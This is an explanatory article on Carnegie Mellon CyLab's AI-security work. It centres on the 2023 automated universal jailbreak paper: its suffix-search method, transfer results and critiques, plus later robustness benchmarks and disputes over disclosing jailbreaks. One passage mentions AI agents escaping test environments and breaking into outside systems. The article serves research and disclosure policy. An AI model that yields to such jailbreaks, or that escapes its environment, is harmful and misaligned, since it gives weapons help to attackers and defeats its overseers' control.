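# Carnegie Mellon CyLab in AI security: influence, collaborators and criticism

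## CyLab, its researchers and its collaborators

The Carnegie Mellon CyLab Security and Privacy Institute, usually called CyLab, is Carnegie Mellon University's research institute for computer security and privacy, in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. The university founded it in 2003 and opened it to all departments. Its members study cryptography, phishing, privacy labels for phone apps, and the security of robots and artificial intelligence (AI).

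In July 2023 a CyLab professor and five co-authors published an automatic method for making chatbots such as ChatGPT answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. Carnegie Mellon publicised the result as partly CyLab's. But two of the co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, and a San Francisco organisation supplied much of the computing power. A private company now describes the paper as its own work. How much of the paper is CyLab's depends on what counts as part of CyLab, which is not obvious.

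### Structure and funding

Nearly all of the roughly forty core faculty listed in CyLab's 2024–2025 review hold their posts in other parts of the university, such as the Computer Science Department or Electrical and Computer Engineering. An exception is Corina Pasareanu, a principal systems scientist whose only listed post is at CyLab. Doctoral students also belong to the departments, because Carnegie Mellon has no Ph.D. programme devoted to security and privacy.

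In 2024–2025, CyLab ran Carnegie Mellon's university-wide search for security and privacy professors for the first time, aiming to fill eight tenure-track posts over several years. A committee from six departments read the applications and sent a short list to the departments that wanted to hire. The first two recruits, Joe Calandrino and Niloofar Mireshghallah, each accepted a joint appointment in two departments. A paper by CyLab members can therefore easily carry Carnegie Mellon's name without mentioning CyLab.

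Companies have paid for part of the institute from the start. When CyLab opened, eWeek reported that 50 companies had signed on as funding partners, including Microsoft, General Motors, Hewlett-Packard and Intel, and that the largest funders would have rights to the intellectual property the lab developed. Pradeep Khosla, the founding director, wanted the technology to have "a fast track to the marketplace". In 2022, the networking company Aryaka agreed to provide money and industry experts for research on new ways to stop attacks. By contrast with the earlier arrangement, the partners planned to release the results as open source, according to Dark Reading's *Aryaka, Carnegie Mellon’s CyLab to Research New Threat Mitigation Techniques* (2022).

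Companies, government agencies and nonprofits now join through the CyLab Partners Program. Partners see research early, have direct contact with faculty, are invited to an annual conference and help define research projects that matter to their business. Staff from Amazon Web Services, Raytheon Technologies, Kyndryl and Eaton attended the October 2023 conference, where CyLab celebrated its twentieth anniversary.

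In its 2023–2024 review, CyLab featured grants to its researchers from government funders, including the National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency and the Office of Naval Research, and from companies, including Google, Amazon, Apple and Cisco. CyLab also gives seed funding to new projects. In 2022, it awarded over $400,000 to 18 faculty and staff. By 2025, the figure had passed $1 million, for 27 projects. The professors who choose the winners consider, among other things, whether a project could later attract government or industry funding.

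### Terms

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. It focuses on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong answer. In the usual illustration, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a pig so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model classifies the pig as another object.

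Chatbots gave attackers a different goal, which was to make a language model answer harmful requests that its safety training had taught it to refuse, such as a request for bomb-building instructions. An input that does this is called a jailbreak. Before 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests.

An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works against another. This matters because anyone can download "open" models and inspect their inner workings, while those of ChatGPT stay on OpenAI's computers. If attacks transfer, keeping a model's workings secret protects it much less than its owner might hope. Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it gets the model to comply.

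Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies first and publishes it after an agreed time for repairs. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses.

### Who made the 2023 jailbreak paper

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a computer search to find strings of mostly meaningless text that make a model likely to comply when a user adds them to a harmful request. They built the strings on open models and found that some also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Carnegie Mellon announced the work in a press release, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, which distributes the credit differently from the paper.

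| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Description in the university's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Zou | Carnegie Mellon; Center for AI Safety | Ph.D. student |
| Zifan Wang | Center for AI Safety | alumnus |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | not mentioned |
| Milad Nasr | Google DeepMind | not mentioned |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon; Bosch Center for AI | associate professor |
| Matt Fredrikson | Carnegie Mellon | associate professor |

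CyLab is missing from the middle column. Zou and colleagues list the same four institutions on the project's website. Carnegie Mellon credited the discovery to researchers at its School of Computer Science, CyLab and the Center for AI Safety. It left out Google DeepMind, Bosch, Carlini and Nasr.

A university naturally writes about its own people, but the press release distorts the picture by leaving out Carlini and Nasr, two of the six researchers who developed the attack. Shortly before, they and others had written a paper on whether safety-trained models withstand deliberate attack. Zou and colleagues cite it for one of the three main parts of their method, forcing a model to begin its reply with a few words of agreement. They also cite it for the problem they solved, which was that the earlier team could not produce reliable attacks by automatic search.

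Wang's part is also easy to miss. According to the university, the group had already broken Meta's open chatbot when Wang decided to try the same attack on ChatGPT. "We didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models and chatbots," Fredrikson said. That experiment produced the finding that made the news. Wang had trained at Carnegie Mellon and published on robust neural networks with Fredrikson in 2021, but by the time of the jailbreak paper he was affiliated with the Center for AI Safety. In its newsletter *AISN #28* (2023), the center describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from AI" through research, field-building and advocacy.

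The acknowledgements suggest that US government agencies and an AI-safety organisation supported the work, rather than CyLab's corporate partners. Zou and colleagues thank the Center for AI Safety for the computing behind many of the experiments. They thank DARPA (the research agency of the US Department of Defense), the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation for funding.

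CyLab's link to the paper is mainly Fredrikson, who is on its core faculty list. In its press release, the university traces the attack back to 2020 work in which he and other researchers from CyLab and the Software Engineering Institute, another Carnegie Mellon unit, fooled image classifiers with small changes to pictures. Kolter is not on the core list for 2024–2025, but that does not quite settle whether he counts, because CyLab applies its name loosely. Its review attributes a study of poisoned training data to "researchers at CyLab", although the professor who led it, Daphne Ippolito of the Language Technologies Institute, is not on the core list either. By that standard, most security research at Carnegie Mellon could count as CyLab's. If only core faculty count, CyLab can claim one of the paper's six authors, plus a share in Zou, whom Fredrikson helped to supervise. "Carnegie Mellon,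 the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind" is a fairer short label for the paper than "CyLab".

### The authors' careers

Fredrikson was an associate professor in 2023 and was still listed as one by CyLab in 2024–2025, with posts in the Computer Science Department and the Software and Societal Systems Department. Zou was a doctoral student. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, Kolter and Fredrikson were his advisers, and he had earlier studied at the University of California, Berkeley. Carlini and Nasr contributed from Google DeepMind, so the paper's authors included employees of a company whose chatbot was one of the paper's targets.

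Kolter's career has changed the most. In 2023 he was an associate professor and also worked at the Bosch Center for AI, a research arm of the German engineering company. The center's undated staff page, *Zico Kolter*, lists his title as Chief Scientist of AI Research. He is now a full professor and, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zico Kolter*, head of the Machine Learning Department, which is separate from CyLab.

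Kolter also holds one of the more powerful oversight jobs in the AI industry, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI appointed him to its board and to the committee in 2024. At first the committee made recommendations, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose products it was reviewing. That September the company removed Altman from the committee, made Kolter chair and gave the committee authority to delay a model's launch until safety concerns were addressed, Fortune (2024) reported. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) also ran, Kolter said the committee's work ranges from the risk of AI helping people with bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

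He still led the committee in September 2026, three years after co-authoring the paper that showed how to break ChatGPT's safeguards. The committee decides whether new OpenAI models are safe to release. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique in safety training, joined it that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), described the committee as having the final decision on new OpenAI models, including the Astra model released the week before.

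### Gray Swan and the conflict of interest

Kolter describes himself on his website as a co-founder and Chief Technical Advisor of Gray Swan AI, an AI-security company. Fredrikson's role is less clear. An unsigned profile on me.sh describes him as the company's leader and a former professor, but CyLab's list contradicts the claim that he is a former professor. The profile is weak evidence, although professors do sometimes run companies while keeping their university posts.

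On Gray Swan's website, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* says "we published the first-ever automated jailbreaking method" and names Zou, Wang and their four co-authors. A leftover drafting note about "my and Aleks Madry's tutorial" suggests that a researcher wrote the text, so "we" may simply mean the authors. A visitor could still conclude that Gray Swan did the research, though the company is not among the affiliations on the 2023 paper. The page also claims more than the paper did. In 2023 the authors wrote that earlier attempts at automatic attacks had achieved "limited success" and that their own method combined elements already in the literature. Still, theirs was the first such attack to work reliably on safety-trained chatbots.

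CyLab researchers commonly found companies based on their research. Norman Sadeh, a CyLab professor, co-founded Wombat Security Technologies to sell anti-phishing tools that grew out of work with Carnegie Mellon colleagues. Proofpoint bought the firm for $225 million in 2018. The university has since launched the CyLab Venture Network, which it says connects the founders of security startups with investors, corporate partners, academics and officials. The network had 29 member companies by 2025.

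The arrangement is more awkward in AI security because researchers who expose a weakness in public create demand for tests and defences against it. If they also own part of a company that sells these, they profit from that demand. This gives them a motive to exaggerate weaknesses, to study the kinds of attack their company can test for, and to judge rival defences harshly. This can happen without bad faith. A researcher who believes the danger is grave will tend both to publish about it and to start a company to deal with it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether conviction or financial interest motivates the work.

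The 2023 paper shows little sign of commercial bias. The researchers released their code, so competitors and critics could check the results for free. They also didn't exaggerate the immediate danger. Fredrikson told the university's press office that the direct harms "may not be especially severe" for the time being, and that his main concern was future systems that act without human supervision. The researchers noted that filters meant to detect adversarial inputs had "universally failed" in computer vision, which would not help anyone planning to sell filters. They urged developers to look for alternatives to repairing models after training. The concern about commercial interests has more force for later work, done once the company existed.

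Funding from the companies under test creates the opposite incentive, since a researcher who depends on it might go easy on the donor. Google, whose Bard was one of the paper's targets, gave Fredrikson one of its 2023 Security and Privacy Awards, according to CyLab's 2023–2024 review. The 2023 paper shows no sign of such leniency, since it openly reports Bard's failure.

Kolter's position at OpenAI is the harder case. He helps lead an AI-security company, whose natural customers are AI developers, and he chairs the committee that decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. A strict verdict from the committee could increase demand for outside testing, and a lenient one could be convenient if the two companies had a business relationship.

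Kolter discloses these roles. His website lists his OpenAI, Gray Swan and Bosch posts, and Bajwa, reporting for Reuters on his appointment to the OpenAI board, also listed the Gray Swan and Bosch roles. He has been less open about his decisions. In September 2026, after AI agents had repeatedly escaped their test environments and broken into outside computer systems, 凤凰网 reported that Kolter had made no public comment and that OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position. Disclosure lets outsiders see that his interests overlap, but to protect the committee's judgement he would also have to step aside from decisions that could affect Gray Swan's business.

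## What the research found and how far it shaped the field

Researchers linked to CyLab had been attacking machine-learning models for eight years before the jailbreak paper. In 2015, Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart published a paper on model inversion, or working backwards from a model's answers to the private data behind them. They showed that attackers can extract personal information using confidence scores, the numbers that indicate how sure a model is of its answers. In 2025, the security conference ACM CCS gave the paper one of its three test-of-time awards, according to ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS The Test-of-Time Award*. The award is better evidence of influence than headlines because the judges had ten years to see what came of the work.

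In 2016, Mahmood Sharif, CyLab's Lujo Bauer and colleagues made eyeglasses that fooled face-recognition systems. The glasses showed that an attacker could do this by choosing what to wear, without access to the image file. Fredrikson and others followed with an attack on image classifiers in 2020.

Some of the same people also worked on defences, without much practical success. Kolter co-developed a defence in 2019 that Zou and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, cite among the best protections against adversarial examples. They concede that hardly anyone uses such methods, which need too much computing, make the model worse at its ordinary job, and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. They also ask whether defences for language models will have the same problems.

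### What the 2023 attack achieved

Zou and colleagues tested their automatically generated strings on five commercial models, with 388 harmful requests they had not used to build the strings. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with.

| Model | Request alone | One short string | Any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3–47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1–34.5% | 46.9% |
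| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 31.7–36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6–37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0–1.8% | 2.1% |

For the last column, the researchers tried up to four strings on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. This raises the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from roughly a third to nearly half. The rule is a fair measure of the danger from someone who wants one particular answer and can keep trying, but a poor test of whether a jailbreak is universal, which depends on how widely a single string works.

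FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, later set a stricter standard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counting a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. Applied to the 388 mixed requests, that standard would admit only one of the 2023 results on commercial models, in which GPT-3.5 complied 79.6% of the time when given a string made by joining three shorter ones. With the same string, GPT-4 complied only 24.2% of the time. It often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

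The researchers tested PaLM-2 more harshly than the other models. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran on settings that produced one fixed reply, but PaLM-2's replies varied, so the researchers drew eight for each string and counted a success if any complied. With four strings, they could check up to 32 PaLM-2 replies for each request.

The paper also contains conflicting figures. The introduction gives success rates of "up to 84%" against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the overview of the results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The authors don't explain these differences. The PaLM-2 and Claude 2 figures are the same throughout. The figures in the table above are the safest to quote because the authors explain how they counted them.

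Some of the most striking results needed human help. When the strings failed on GPT-3.5, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. The published example of a successful attack on Claude 2 began with a word game that a person had devised. Without such help, the strings almost always failed on Claude 2.

### How well the attack transfers

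The researchers built their strings chiefly on an open model called Vicuna, and people were surprised that the strings also worked on ChatGPT. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested more widely whether such strings work on other models. They built three new strings with each of the same combinations of open models, tried them on 13 open models, and measured how much each string raised compliance compared with the request alone.

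Strings often worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but had a mean effect of zero on safety-trained versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling, even for the requests used to build them, which should have favoured the attack. Strings did not transfer between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models. Even when Meade and colleagues built strings directly on the larger model, they raised its compliance by an average of only four percentage points.

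A model's resistance to attack depended heavily on how developers had trained it. Models trained with human feedback or similar methods, which teach a model to prefer some answers over others, resisted well. Models that had only learned to copy examples of good answers were much weaker, even when they looked safe in ordinary tests. Meade and colleagues made one such model by training it on Llama 2's replies. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five benchmarks, but attacks quickly succeeded against it.

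GPT-3.5 had the stronger kind of training, but Meade and colleagues still reproduced the successful attack on it, while seeing little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had already offered the most likely explanation. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image models had already shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its copy. The paper's best result against a commercial model may therefore be due in good part to the choice of Vicuna. Zou and colleagues suggested making similar copies of GPT-4 and Claude to see whether attacks on those models would improve too.

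Meade and colleagues changed the experiment by using a smaller, more varied set of requests, scoring replies differently and stopping each search after 24 hours. They don't deny that strings capable of breaking the stronger models exist, but they object that the 2023 method doesn't find them reliably. On the evidence they are right, and the word "transferable" in the 2023 paper's title needed qualifying.

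Later work has examined why transfer happens. For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), including Kolter, generated 10,000 strings on each of four open models. They found that some requests were easy to break with many strings, and that some strings worked on many requests. Occasionally, a string failed on the request it was made for but worked on others. Strings also transferred better from a harder-to-break model to an easier one than the reverse.

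Ball and colleagues traced much of this to the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Models were easier to jailbreak on requests that only weakly activated this direction, and the strings that transferred best pushed the model's activity furthest away from it. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a string would work on both. Transfer does occur, but inconsistently. All four models were small or fairly old, the largest being a version of Vicuna, so the findings may not hold for the leading commercial systems of 2026.

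### Influence on research and testing

The most quoted verdict on the jailbreak paper came from Jha, who told the New York Times it was "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink its safeguards (Metz, 2023). Metz introduced him as a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor and Google researcher, but didn't mention that Jha had written the model inversion paper with Fredrikson, or that two of the new paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind. Jha knows the subject well and may have been right, but his praise shouldn't count as an outsider's. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped to test the technology behind ChatGPT, said more narrowly that the work showed the "brittleness" of existing defences.

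The attack has clearly influenced other researchers. On Gray Swan's website, Zou and colleagues report that their work was cited more than 400 times in less than a year. Citation counts can be misleading, but other teams also adopted the attack as a standard tool. Meade and colleagues chose it partly for its popularity, and Ball and colleagues call it the most frequently used attack of its kind.

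New defences followed quickly. Meade and colleagues list filters that detect unnatural text, and a method by Robey and others that alters a few characters of the input, because many attacks fail after small changes. Both exploit weaknesses in strings that look like gibberish, so they would probably do less against a jailbreak written in fluent English.

Other researchers also adopted the paper's test set, AdvBench, despite its faults. It contains 500 harmful requests, but 25 of them include the word "bomb", so a string that works on one is more likely to work on the others. Meade and colleagues also criticise the "brittle" scoring, which checked replies for set phrases. Zou and colleagues describe success in the paper as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request. Matching phrases can't determine whether a reply meets that standard, and they say that doing so may require human judgement.

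Researchers have since built better benchmarks to replace the original test. Zou and Wang, who helped create that test, also helped produce HarmBench in 2024. Ball and colleagues used another benchmark, the 100-request JailbreakBench, with an AI judge that agreed with human reviewers 98.65% of the time.

The effect on AI companies' own testing is harder to establish. The companies could block the published strings, and Zou and colleagues expected their examples to stop working. Jailbreak tests are now routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on them that covers both fixed attacks and attacks that unfold over several messages. This section doesn't show that OpenAI uses the 2023 method or began testing because of it. The paper gave companies a new kind of attack to worry about, but OpenAI had already asked outsiders to look for ways to misuse its newest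 chatbot before releasing it, as Metz reported in the same article.

The paper's own experiments undercut Gray Swan's claim to the "first-ever automated jailbreaking method". The researchers compared their method with AutoPrompt, an automatic technique from 2020. On Vicuna, a single AutoPrompt string worked on 98% of requests it hadn't seen before, matching the new attack. The new method did better on Llama 2, with a success rate of 84% against AutoPrompt's 35%. The researchers had adapted AutoPrompt to the task, though, so it may not have been used as a jailbreak before. The paper's claim is more careful than Gray Swan's: to be the first to show reliable transfer of automatically generated universal jailbreaks across a wide range of models. Meade and colleagues' work casts doubt on the word "reliable" too.

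### Why progress is hard to measure

Carlini, who co-wrote the jailbreak paper, has since helped make a broader case against this kind of research. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has left the field with vaguer questions and less trustworthy answers. They fear that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

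In attacks on image models, the attacker could change each pixel by a small fixed amount and succeeded if the model named the wrong object. Even that simple problem remains largely unsolved. With language models, nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", and the attacker can type anything. Some successes are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied.

Scoring attacks is no easier. Rando and colleagues call the text matching used in 2023 a crude proxy, but they also find problems with its usual replacement, which is to use a second language model as a judge. These judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack might also fool both the target and the judge. If a company used the same judge to filter its model's replies, it would get a perfect score no matter how many dangerous answers the judge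 missed.

Outsiders also struggle to repeat tests on commercial systems, because developers change these systems without notice. Meade and colleagues gave this as a reason for saying little about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose developer might have quietly blocked the attack.

In 2025, Rando and colleagues observed that people still beat automatic methods at finding the worst failures, often through role play or long conversations. This conflicts with the 2023 paper, in which Zou and colleagues suspected that automatic attacks, being faster and more effective than manual ones, would make many existing safeguards inadequate. The 2023 method did show that a computer could find jailbreaks without much human ingenuity.

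The pessimism may be excessive, because testers can fix some of these problems by stating their rules. FAR.AI gives a clear threshold for success and an estimated cost of reaching it. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) includes a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks, but it also rewards answers to harmless questions, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. Neither approach settles what counts as harmful, though Artificial Analysis avoids the hardest cases by starting with harms that almost everyone condemns.

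### How robust leading models are in 2026

The best-protected models are now expensive to break, while others are still very cheap to break. FAR.AI automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models for its leaderboard, published in July 2026. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one that worked only for cyberattacks cost $24.

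These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A model that withstood the test could also still be broken. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with cyberattacks under a universal jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he had no obvious reason to undermine its results.

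Newer models show a similar spread. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, one attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures are 1.4% and 5.7%. Kolter's ties to Gray Swan and OpenAI are a reason to treat these figures with caution, although FAR.AI also found an OpenAI model much harder to break than a Google one.

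The counting rule matters here as much as it did in 2023. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one break after 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may notice the attacker and close the account. Even so, a low success rate per attempt is limited reassurance when an attacker can easily try many times.

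Some developers have fallen well behind others on safeguards. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous version worked unchanged.

The strongest models resist attacks through several layers of protection. Their developers screen both requests and replies, for example, and use separate monitors to check the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer. Zou and colleagues had expected filters to help little, because they thought attackers could defeat the filter and the model together as easily as the model alone. So far, that has been too pessimistic about low-effort attacks on the best-defended systems. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique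 in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Stricter filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, says the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also says the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity filters broad enough to block some harmless requests while it worked on making them more accurate.

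## The dispute over publishing universal jailbreaks

### The release in July 2023

Zou and colleagues published their attack on Thursday 27 July 2023. According to Metz, they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about it "earlier in the week", so the companies had about three days' notice. The researchers say in the paper that they shared "preliminary results" with those three companies and Meta before publication, but they give no dates, so some of the companies may have heard sooner.

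The researchers released the paper, the code for building new strings, their test requests and a website with examples. The paper's appendix shows complete strings that worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. Metz reported that the researchers kept other strings back to limit misuse. They also cut dangerous details from some replies in the paper. For their website, Zou and colleagues chose examples whose replies they judged too vague or indirect to do much harm. But once the code was out, anyone who could run it could make more strings, so keeping some back only hindered people who couldn't.

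Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave Metz polite but vague replies, and none of them objected to publication or promised a fix. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was looking for ways to block such attacks and had more work to do. Hannah Wong of OpenAI welcomed the disclosure and said the company was constantly making its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said Bard already had guardrails like those the research suggested, and that Google would improve them.

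### The arguments for and against publication

Zou and colleagues defended full publication in a short ethics section. They argued that their techniques were easy to implement, resembled published ones, and would have been within reach of any dedicated team. Because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, they considered the added harm small "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as language models began to act on their own, and wanted to make the danger clear.

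Their suggestions for future research imply another argument for publishing, which is that defenders need an attack to use in adversarial training. This was the best defence known from earlier work, and it involves developers attacking their own model and then training it to respond correctly.

Neither of the outside experts Metz quoted objected to publication, and Meade and colleagues criticised the method's reliability, not its release. The objections considered here apply to publishing jailbreaks in general and do not come from named critics of this paper.

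The claim that the techniques were already known is the weakest part of the defence. In the same paper, the researchers ask why such attacks did not exist yet, and Carlini and Nasr's earlier failure suggests that knowing the techniques was not enough to build one. Another team would probably have found a working combination before long, given how well the adapted AutoPrompt did on Vicuna. Even so, publication gave the method to people who could not have developed it themselves.

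Publishing working code lowers the skill an attacker needs even further. Rebuilding the method from a written description takes some expertise in machine learning, running finished code mostly takes a suitable computer, and pasting in a published string takes neither. Open code also makes a result easier to check, which mattered here because Meade and colleagues had doubts about how well the attacks transfer between models.

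The claim that publication added little harm is more convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with what else the researchers say. On their website, Zou and colleagues contrast handwritten jailbreaks, which companies can often patch easily, with their own attack, which can produce a virtually unlimited number of strings and may never be fully fixable. An attack that much harder to stop should have added considerable harm. Both claims can be true only if jailbroken chatbots were of little use to criminals in 2023, whichever jailbreak they used. That was probably true of chatbots then, but it no longer is.

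In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram was teaching members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals had also used jailbreaks. They don't connect either group with the 2023 method. Still, researchers can't withdraw a technique after publishing it, so they have to consider its use on future models as well as current ones.

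Three days also gave the companies very little time for repairs. They could block the particular strings they had seen, but the underlying weakness remained. This supports both sides of the dispute. If no complete repair exists, waiting for one means never publishing. But with a month or two's notice, the companies might have had a partial repair, such as filters for unnatural text, running before the code came out.

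The defences and better tests that followed support the argument that defenders need known attacks. The researchers could have told the four companies privately, but publication also reached academics with no connection to any company and the developers of other open models on which the strings worked, including Falcon, Pythia and ChatGLM. The researchers were right to publish the finding, but they could have kept most of the benefit at less risk by giving the companies more time and releasing the code later.

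### Coordinated disclosure at CERT/CC

Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) already specialised in telling many companies about a shared flaw. It has handled reports of software flaws since 1988 and belongs to the university's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), not to CyLab. Zou and colleagues mention only contacting the companies directly.

Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the center forwards a report to the affected companies as soon as practical and tells them when it plans to publish. It may also tell companies whose products are unaffected, if they can help with a solution. It publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, and includes the affected companies' statements even if those companies disagree with its assessment. The center can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if a repair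 means changing an industry standard or the core of an operating system.

CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day rule as a new policy in October 2000. The center considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation, and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also opposes keeping unrepaired flaws secret. In its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to disclose them often go public on their own to force the company to act.

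If the researchers had waited 45 days from the week of their warning, they would have published in early September 2023. Government Technology reported in 2000 that CERT/CC would also continue to withhold "exploits", code that shows how to take advantage of a flaw. By the standards of CERT/CC, a center at their own university, Zou and colleagues were right to publish without waiting for a complete repair, but they gave too little notice and published too much detail.

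Those standards suit ordinary software better than language models. A software company can usually patch the faulty code, which stops the attack on every machine that installs the patch. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in how the whole model learned to respond. The developer can block known strings, add filters or retrain the model, but each step may only lower the attack success rate without bringing it to zero. The policy allows more time for difficult repairs, but it is unclear how much more to allow when no complete repair is in prospect.

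Specialists saw the problem before the jailbreak paper was published. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), all from the SEI, considered what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers, the identifiers the security industry uses to track software flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) described the reporting of AI harms as still ad hoc, with no structured process for disclosing or dealing with flaws.

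### Reporting a jailbreak in 2025 and 2026

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Developers of the underlying models did better, with 8% lacking a channel and 48% mentioning AI flaws.

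The policies that mention AI treat jailbreaks very differently from other flaws. The table shows how many policies accept or exclude reports of each kind of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Hostile instructions fed to a model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
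| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because companies want to hear about flaws that expose customers' data or their own intellectual property. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a full repair may be infeasible. The first reason overlooks people the user might go on to harm. As for the second, Zou and colleagues thought the public should know about the lack of a complete repair, whereas Google treated it as a reason not to take reports.

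Piao and colleagues counted seven companies that changed their rules on AI flaws in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. The jailbreak paper may have contributed, but so many companies were adding chatbots to their products in those years that the timing is only weak evidence of its influence.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers in 2026 with any concrete way to report a dangerous jailbreak. Both companies ran bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They chose who could take part, graded the findings by unpublished criteria and required a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants needed its express consent to disclose even jailbreaks it had already fixed.

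Under such terms, a researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models might not be free to warn the other companies. The 2023 researchers told at least three companies about the same attack within days. If they had submitted it to a programme like this, they might have needed one company's permission to alert its competitors and to publish the paper.

At other companies, a report could go without a human reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google offered buttons for flagging a bad response, but no way to describe the method used to produce it.

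Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. The agreements would also let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body modelled on CERT/CC to grade jailbreaks and coordinate repairs. Both look for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from the paid, open channels they recommend. Their proposal still suits jailbreaks better than the companies' current terms, because a fixed period lets researchers publish even if a jailbreak is never completely repaired.

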